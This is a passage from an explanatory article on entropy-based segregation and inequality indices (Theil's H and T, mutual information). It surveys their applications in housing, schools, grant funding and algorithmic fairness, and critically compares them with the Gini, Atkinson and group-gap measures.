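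The totals also differ when populations have different mixes. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of a city and its members all live in one neighbourhood with nobody else. H is 1, because the separation is complete. The divergence index is only 0.08, because most residents live in a neighbourhood whose mix is almost the same as the city's. H is more useful for measuring how isolated the minority is, and the divergence index for measuring how much places differ from the city on average.

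H has another problem when neighbourhoods overlap, as they do if a researcher draws a circle around each person's home. The circles can be more diverse on average than the city, which makes H negative, whereas the divergence index can't be negative.

### The case for mutual information

The divergence index for a whole population has the same formula as mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory that measures how much knowing someone's location reveals about their group. H is mutual information divided by E.

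Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2026), in *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition*, derive mutual information from three common ideas of segregation.

Segregation can be defined as the average dissimilarity between each unit's mix and the population's mix. One can then require that the population's mix be the best single summary of the units, and that merging groups never increase dissimilarity. With three or more groups and under some technical conditions, only the divergence used above meets both requirements.

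If segregation is defined as the population's diversity minus the average diversity of its units, and diversity must split exactly into diversity between broad groups and diversity within them, then entropy is the only possible measure of diversity, apart from a constant multiplier.

If segregation is the association between group and place, a theorem singles out mutual information as the measure that satisfies six properties. One of these is symmetry, meaning that the segregation of groups across places equals the segregation of places across groups.

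Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be split by region and by ethnic group in the same way. In their example of four fictional cities in two districts, merging the cities into districts loses 22.7% of the information, and 20.9 of those percentage points come from the South, whose two cities have very different populations. They also apply the method to ethnic segregation in England and Wales in the 2021 census, but don't regard any index as best for every purpose.

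*Entropy-based Segregation Indices* also favours mutual information over H for splitting total segregation into parts and for tracking changes in segregation separately from changes in the population's mix. When H is split by district, a district's weight depends on its diversity as well as its size. In the four-school example, each district has an H of 0.33 and half the students, but its weight is 0.36 instead of 0.5. With mutual information, each district's weight is its share of students. But complete separation gives a mutual information of 1 in a 50/50 population and only 0.08 in a 99/1 population, so a reader needs to know E to tell whether a value is high.

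### Friendships as well as addresses

H and mutual information do not depend on how units are arranged in space. If each neighbourhood in a city contains only one group, H is 1 whether the groups alternate like the squares of a chessboard or one group occupies the whole west side.

Happenhofer and colleagues address this with a framework, posted in September 2026, that measures segregation by who is connected to whom. They compare the pattern of friendships between groups with the pattern expected if people formed friendships at random, and divide the difference by its value when groups have no contact. If people make friends only within their own region and without regard to group, and the difference is measured by the divergence used above, the result is H. Under the same assumptions about friendships, another measure of difference gives the dissimilarity index.

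The framework separates geographical segregation, which arises because people mostly befriend those who live nearby, from social segregation, which arises because people prefer their own group wherever they live. Two cities with identical maps have the same H but can differ greatly in both kinds of segregation, so better housing policy might help in one and do little in the other.

The researchers fitted a model to counts of Facebook friendships between US postal areas, together with census and survey data. They found that social segregation was stronger than geographical segregation. It was especially strong between Black and White people, between people with and without a college degree, and between high earners and everyone else. Facebook publishes only counts between areas, so the researchers inferred the links between groups from the model.

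### Segregation and algorithms

Few studies use H to measure outcomes that algorithms shape. The clearest example is *Can Desegregation Close the Racial Gap in High School Coursework?* (Sethi, 2023), which simulates school assignments. Sethi started from a 2002 survey of 28,579 Texas high-school students. He used an optimisation procedure to produce alternative racial mixes for the schools at different levels of H, keeping each school's capacity and the state's overall mix fixed, and then randomly reassigned students to match them.

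As H fell, teachers became less likely to encourage Black and Hispanic students to apply to college, but these students became more likely to take college-preparatory courses. In the model, the increase comes from the influence of their White classmates' choices. Sethi estimated that influence by comparing adjacent graduating classes in the same school. The mix of students presumably differs only a little between such classes, so the predictions for large reassignments are less certain.

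In *Multidimensional Urban Segregation*, Olteanu, Hazan and colleagues (2017) used a neural network to create the groups, sorting nearly 1,000 census blocks in Paris into types. They then used H to measure how unevenly the types were spread over 91 neighbourhoods. H was 0.50 for types based on income, 0.28 for types based on age and education, and 0.60 for types based on housing and local services. Their own index, which compares similarity with geographical distance, instead ranked income as more segregated than services.

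These values of H are probably too high. With only about ten blocks per neighbourhood, randomly shuffling the types would still give an H of roughly 0.1. The services analysis had six types instead of four, which slightly raises the H expected by chance.

Other studies of school assignment use different measures or a theoretical model. *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools* (2023) describes an algorithm that reassigns census blocks to schools to minimise dissimilarity, a Gini index or the variance ratio, and it mentions Theil's index only as an option for others to try. *Zoned Out* (2025) compares segregation by wealth under neighbourhood schools and two school-choice algorithms. With deferred acceptance, students apply in order of preference and schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority. With top trading cycles,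 students can in effect swap their priorities at different schools. In a model with two levels of wealth, top trading cycles always produced the most segregation. Deferred acceptance produced less than neighbourhood schools in only a small minority of the cases that the model doesn't settle in general.

Audits of online platforms have borrowed methods from research on housing, but they have not used H. *On Quantifying Knowledge Segregation in Society* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2017) proposed five measures of "information segregation", which treat types of news as neighbourhoods. Someone who follows two types counts as half a person in each. The researchers sorted 400 news pages on Facebook into five political categories and used a formula based on the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each group of US users was spread across them. Of the four racial groups, Hispanic users had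 the most even access and Asian American users the least. Among political groups, very conservative users had the least even access.

*A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2019) applied two of these measures, evenness and concentration, to film recommendations. The study simulated 1,100 users who moved from film to film, some always following the site's suggestions and others often ignoring them. IMDb's recommendations separated the users least by genre, followed by Netflix's, and Google Play's separated them most. The comparison is imperfect because the data covered 172,582 films on IMDb but only 2,143 on Google Play, and the sites define genres differently.

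Dash and colleagues also computed the entropy of the genres that each simulated user saw. They could have calculated H with little extra work by comparing the average entropy within groups of users with the entropy for all users together.

### T in research funding

Researchers also use T itself outside economics. Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, applied it to grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They used the amount each lead investigator received in each year from 1985 to 2020.

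Inequality rose from the early 1990s to 2006 and then levelled off. It rose again after budget cuts in 2013, peaked around 2017 and had fallen almost back to its 2013 level by 2020. In 2020 the top 1% of investigators received a median of $4.8 million, compared with $0.4 million for everyone else.

Lauer and Roychowdhury then split T by career stage, gender, race and type of degree. As usual with a few large groups, the within-group part was larger than the between-group part in every year for all four splits. Because only 643 of the 34,936 investigators in 2020 were Black, the between-group part for Black and other investigators would have been only 0.019 even if the Black investigators had received no money. About 78% of the Black investigators had only one grant, compared with 66% of the White ones.

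The data also leave out everyone whose application failed. Adding people with zero funding raises T by the logarithm of the factor by which the population grows. If one applicant in four received a grant, including the others would add ln 4, or 1.39. In *SCIRIGOR*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) turned the NIH analysis into a test for AI agents and confirmed that the two parts add up to the total in every year. They caution that the split is an accounting exercise about funded investigators and doesn't identify causes or describe applicants.

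Among the 1,097 organisations with such grants in 2020, the top tenth received about 70% of the money. When Lauer and Roychowdhury grouped organisations by type, they found substantial inequality between groups, because medical schools received far more than the rest. Grouping them by region or state left most of the inequality within groups.

### Networks, health, software and irrigation

Simmons and colleagues use T to measure how centralised a network is, treating each node's number of links as its amount. In a ring of seven nodes, everyone has two links, so T is zero. In a star, one node has six links and the others have one each, which gives a T of 0.357, the highest value for a connected network of that size. But T is also zero when every node is linked to every other, because it depends only on how many links each node has. Simmons and colleagues therefore propose a related index calculated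 from the whole pattern of links, and prove that it is never lower than T.

Health researchers often calculate T from rates for regions or social groups, such as infant mortality rates. T is far higher for death rates than for survival rates, just as it is for a model's error rates than for its accuracies, so a study should state which rates it uses.

Software engineers can use T to summarise measurements of files, such as their length, because an average does not show how the code is distributed. Ten files with an average of 100 lines have a T of zero if they are all the same length, and 1.80 if one has 910 lines and the others have 10 each. Engineers can also split T by programming language or team.

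For irrigation, the amount is the water each farm receives per hectare, and a natural division is between farms near the head of a canal and those near its tail. Suppose two farms at the head get 1,000 and 900 millimetres in a season, while two at the tail get 500 and 400. T is 0.068, and 96% of it comes from the difference between head and tail. This between-group share is informative even with only two groups, and it is a reason to change how the canal distributes water before looking into differences between neighbouring farms. If the farms grow different crops, one should first divide each farm's water by what its crop needs.

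## When does another measure serve better?

The Theil index measures how unequal a set of amounts is. An auditor usually also wants to know, for example, which group is worse off, how the worst-served group fares and whether a change has helped anyone. Simpler measures often show these more directly.

### Who is worse off, and by how much?

T is never negative and doesn't depend on who has which amount, so it can't show which group loses. Suppose three models each assess 500 women and 500 men who all deserve approval. An approval counts as a benefit of 1 and a refusal as 0.

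| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly refused | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Men wrongly refused | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Difference, women minus men | 15 points | −15 points | 0 |
| Ratio, women to men | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rate in the worst-served group | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Between-group part of T | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Total T | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.223 |

Models A and B have the same T, although women suffer most of the errors in model A and men in model B. The difference between the groups' error rates shows which group is worse off, in a unit that people understand. Out of every hundred women and hundred men, model A wrongly refuses 15 more women than men. The ratio of the rates shows that a woman's risk is four times a man's. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If model A's error rates fell to 4% for women and 0.5% for men, the difference would shrink to 3.5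 points but the ratio would double to 8. It is therefore best to publish both groups' rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

The rate in the worst-served group doesn't improve when a developer treats the better-off group worse, as the move from A to C shows. But it leaves out every other group, and when there are many small groups, one may rank last only by chance.

The between-group part of T is more useful with many groups than with two, which have only one gap between them. Eleven languages have 55 pairwise gaps, and one number that uses all the rates is easier to compare across models.

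### The Gini coefficient, top shares and the Atkinson index

Other indices of total inequality have the same blind spot about groups, but they weigh parts of the distribution differently. Here are two sets of four incomes with a mean of 25:

| | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 17, 17, 17, 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Richest person's share | 40% | 49% |
| T | 0.106 | 0.133 |
| Atkinson index, aversion 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
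| Atkinson index, aversion 2 | 0.232 | 0.187 |

T and the top share rank the incomes with one rich person as more unequal, but the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index with strong inequality aversion rank them as more equal, because the poorest person has 17 instead of 10. Neither ranking is wrong, so reporting only one index means choosing between them.

The Gini coefficient is easier to read than T because it always lies between 0 and 1. Rampisela notes that this matters more when people interpret the value itself than when they only rank models by it. In *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, Mendez and Kampik (2026) score a distribution of 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 by subtracting each index from 1. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 and T is 0.432, so they describe the distribution as somewhat fairer under T. But the two values can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. T can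 reach ln 6, or 1.79, for six people, so if one person had everything, the score based on T would be −0.79, outside the range from 0 to 1 that they require.

A top share is the easiest of these measures to explain, but it doesn't measure inequality below the cut-off. The top 1% share, for example, is the same however the rest is divided among the other 99%.

The Atkinson index makes the value judgement explicit. It starts from the equal income that somebody would consider as good as the actual, unequal incomes. The more they dislike inequality, the lower this equal income is. For aversion ε it is

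(average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

and for ε = 1 it is the geometric mean. The index is the percentage by which this falls short of the actual mean. For the incomes 10, 20, 30 and 40, the equivalent equal income is 23.6 at ε = 0.5, 22.1 at ε = 1 and 19.2 at ε = 2.

The Atkinson index with inequality aversion ε ranks distributions in the same order as GE(1 − ε). T would correspond to an aversion of zero, but the Atkinson index is always 0 there, so T has no exact counterpart. For very small ε, the index is approximately ε × T. T therefore measures the welfare loss from inequality per unit of aversion when aversion is close to zero.

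To measure their aversion to inequality, which is ε in the Atkinson index, LinkedIn asked its decision-makers a question described in *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri et al., 2020). A company expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from one half of its users. How few visits would you accept to reduce that share to 70%? Someone who would accept 900,000 has an ε of about 0.2, and someone who would accept 750,000 has an ε of about 0.5. An ε of 1 or more wouldn't work well here, because the index then equals 1 whenever any user has no visits.

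Auditors can also get statistical guarantees for some of these measures, using the method in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023). Two models with the same average loss can spread it very differently over people, so the method uses a validation sample to bound the whole distribution of losses from above and below. It then derives upper limits for the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index or the gap between two groups. These limits hold with a chosen probability whatever the shape of the distribution. The paper's main examples don't include T.

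### Which fairness metrics move together?

Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, tested whether the many fairness metrics in use measure different things. They computed 30 metrics from AIF360, 26 of which evaluate a model's predictions, on seven datasets. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression with and without two fairness methods, on 25 splits of the data. They then grouped metrics whose values rose and fell together.

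The 26 metrics formed seven clusters. One contains the total indices T, GE(2) and the coefficient of variation. Another contains the six between-group versions of these. A third contains eight differences and ratios of approval rates and of error rates for people with the same true label. The total and between-group versions of T therefore behave differently, although they use the same benefit function.

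The medians for the defendants' data show how differently they respond to a fairness method:

| | No fairness method | Reweighting | Fairness penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 26.4 points | 4.9 points | 20.5 points |
| Total T | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.269 |
| Between-group part of T | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Reweighting closed most of the gap between groups but hardly changed total T. On the German loan data, T did fall, from 0.083 to 0.073 with reweighting and to 0.064 with the penalty. But the models' approval rate also rose, from 94.5% to 97.5% and 99% respectively. About 70% of those applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would give a T of 0.058. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from the models moving closer to approving everyone.

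Majumder and colleagues called both Theil clusters insensitive because their values varied little between splits, and concluded that nobody should criticise a fairness analysis for leaving them out. This is reasonable for total T and group fairness, but the evidence is weaker for the between-group part because its values are tiny. On the defendants' data, its median and its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) were both 0.002, while the approval gap had a median of 26 points and an interquartile range of 5. The between-group part therefore varied far more relative to its size.

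The labels "fair" and "unfair" are even less informative. By convention, AIF360 treats any metric whose ideal value is zero as fair if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. By this rule GE(2) was unfair on two datasets, T on five and the coefficient of variation on all seven, even though the last is calculated directly from GE(2). If false positives and false negatives are equally common, the cut-off requires an accuracy of about 80% for GE(2), 86% for T and 99.5% for the coefficient of variation as the toolkit then computed it.

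A cut-off of 0.1 for the between-group part of T allows very large gaps between groups. With two equally large groups and an overall mean benefit of 1, the between-group part reaches 0.1 only when the group means are about 0.56 and 1.44. At that point, one group's approval rate is about 44 percentage points below its base rate, and the other's is about 44 points above.

The metrics disagreed widely, with between 23% and 77% of them marking a given dataset as unfair. On the Adult dataset, reweighting moved 13 metrics towards their ideal value and 13 away from it. The recommendation to decide what kind of fairness matters and then use one metric from the matching cluster is sensible, but the clusters come from one type of classifier and could change with others.

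### Can total inequality stand in for gaps between groups?

Companies often don't know their users' race or age, and in some areas, such as lending, the law may forbid them to ask. An index of total inequality needs no such data, but lower total inequality doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups.

Overall inequality and the gap between groups can change independently. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six people in two groups. Swapping the amounts of one person from each group leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25 but closes the gap between the groups. If people instead transfer amounts only within their own groups, the Gini coefficient drops to 0.21 and the gap stays the same.

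Ghosh and colleagues then examined a real platform, using 269 million tweets that about 174,600 Twitter users posted in 2021. An earlier project had matched the accounts to US voter records, which gave each user's gender, race, age and party. For each day, they computed the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share of likes and retweets per author. They compared these with two measures of group gaps: the average deviation of the group means from their own average, and 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest.

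On days when total inequality was higher, the average deviation between groups also tended to be higher. The rank correlation reached 0.61 for groups formed by one characteristic and 0.78 for groups formed by two, such as race and gender. The correlation with the ratio measure was weaker, and there was no significant correlation for political affiliation alone.

Despite the paper's title, Ghosh and colleagues did not reduce inequality in this study, and they acknowledge that their results are correlations. The link may also be partly arithmetic. The average deviation is measured in likes and retweets, so it doubles if everyone's total doubles, while the Gini coefficient and the top share don't change. One viral tweet raises the top share, and it also raises the mean of its author's group, especially if the group is small. This could explain why the correlation was strongest for the smaller,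 combined groups and weak for the ratio measure, which doesn't depend on volume.

LinkedIn's experiments are better evidence about causes, because the company compares users who receive a new feature with users who don't. One feature notified active job seekers of suitable vacancies within minutes. It lowered inequality in engagement and raised engagement more among poorly connected members than well-connected ones. Staff at LinkedIn look for such group differences after they have used the total index to flag an experiment, which seems the right order. They also estimate the effect on the whole site, because a feature offered only to moderately and highly active users can reduce inequality among them while leaving the least active users further behind.

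The within-group part of the Theil index can't be negative, so the between-group part can't exceed total T for any possible grouping, including ones that nobody recorded. On social media this limit is too high to be useful. If the top 1% of authors receive half of all likes, T is at least 1.61, whereas the between-group part for two equal groups would be only 0.69 even if one group received every like.

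### Choosing the measure that hides the problem

With so many measures available, a developer can look for one that makes a model appear fair. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call this practice fairness hacking and distinguish two forms of it. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

In the form closest to p-hacking, the developer keeps one metric and varies the characteristic that defines the groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, an algorithm that was right 75% of the time and 1,000 yes/no characteristics assigned at random. They built in no bias, but some characteristics showed a gap by chance and others showed none. Someone who wanted to prove bias, or its absence, could pick a characteristic that supported the claim.

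They report that the same is possible with the Theil index. This can't apply to the total index for a fixed set of decisions, because its value doesn't depend on which characteristic one picks. It can apply to a version that uses groups, or to the total index if the simulation draws new decisions each time. With the total index, a developer would more likely change the benefit function, the favourable label or the parameter of the family.

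In the other form, the groups stay the same and the metric changes. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use. Of twelve metrics, four indicated a bias against white people and eight against Black people. When they simulated an algorithm whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, three metrics still showed no bias.

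On all seven datasets in the 30-metric study, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates failed AIF360's test, while the between-group part of T passed. A company that reported only the second result could truthfully say that its model had met a published fairness threshold in all seven cases.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the metric and the groups before seeing the results, reporting confidence intervals, and adjusting the intervals for the number of comparisons. In the medical data, the model recognised high users of care 12.1 points less often in one racial group than in the other. The 95% interval ran from 0.3 to 23.8 points, but it included zero after adjustment for all 134 characteristics. The adjustment protects against false alarms, but a developer could also use it to hide a gap by testing many irrelevant characteristics until every interval is wide enough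 to include zero, which is another reason to fix the list in advance.

### Is equality the right goal?

Some objections apply to every measure of equality, even when people use it honestly. The best known is levelling down, where a gap closes only because some people become worse off, as in the move from model A to model C. Total T rises in that move, but levelling down can also lower it. If people with 10, 20, 30 and 40 all end up with 10, T falls from 0.106 to zero.

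Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, add an example about need from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten patients each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If each patient gets four units, T is zero because the shares are equal, but everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight of them saves those eight but raises T to 0.22. Counting survival as the benefit mostly fixes this problem, since T is then −ln of the share who survive, but T is undefined if nobody does.

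A similar problem is that equality is a plausible goal mainly among people who are equally deserving, while the standard benefit allows for only two levels of desert, one for each true label.

One alternative is to measure welfare instead of equality. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari and colleagues raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1, such as 1/2 (the square root), and add up the results. Any gain raises the total, and the same gain raises it more when it goes to someone who has less. Levelling down therefore always lowers the total. With square roots, it drops from 19.4 to 12.6 when the four incomes all become 10.

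This approach has the opposite weakness, because it counts undeserved approvals as welfare. If 30% of people deserve approval, approving everyone gives an average welfare of 1.29 on the standard benefits, compared with 1.00 for a classifier that makes no errors. Heidari and colleagues limit such approvals by minimising prediction error while requiring a minimum level of welfare.

Another option is to give priority to the worst off. John Rawls argued for making the least advantaged group as well off as possible, and some researchers train models to do the same for the group with the worst average. Hertweck and colleagues object that this can miss the people it is meant to help. Suppose 95 members of one group have 100 each and the other five have nothing, while everybody in a second group has 90. The second group has the lower mean, so a method that improves the worst group's average ignores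 the five people with nothing. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals instead, and checking whether one group is over-represented among them.

A third possibility is a minimum standard for every group, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call "levelling up". If deserving applicants in every group had to have at least an 85% chance of approval, model A would have to approve more of the deserving women, and refusing more men would not help meet the standard. But the rule would allow a large gap between groups above the minimum.

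Hertweck and colleagues also argue that fairness metrics and theories of justice have different purposes. In their view, a theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally be distributed among individuals. Real systems always depart from this ideal, and fairness metrics show whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. A system should therefore be tested both against the ideal and for group differences in the departures, and passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

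T fits this view quite well if the ideal is equality. In one of their examples, all students deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group. If that group is 5 of 100 students, and a B is worth 3 points and a C 2, total T is only 0.003, but all of it lies between groups. In another example, a bank decides on loans by tossing a coin. Total T is 0.69 because half the applicants get nothing, but the between-group part is about zero. T is unsuitable for other ideals. If the ideal is that everyone has enough, for example, the natural check is to compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold.

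Defenders of the index can reply that most of these objections are to equality as a goal, and that T should be read alongside other measures. Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat the Atkinson index this way, as "a complement, not a substitute" for the usual checks on bias. They multiply the total number of visits by 1 minus the index, so a change that only takes visits away from active users lowers the result. Li and colleagues similarly held accuracy roughly constant when they compared ways of sharing exposure.

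The reply is convincing for exposure, revenue or grants, where the average amount does not determine how it is distributed. It is weaker for T computed with the standard benefit, which adds little information beyond accuracy when errors are rare.

The Atkinson index also works better than T for adjusting an average for inequality. Multiplying the mean by 1 − T resembles LinkedIn's calculation, but the result rises when somebody with more than about 2.72 times the mean loses a little, even if nobody else gains. With the Atkinson index in place of T, a loss to anyone lowers the result.
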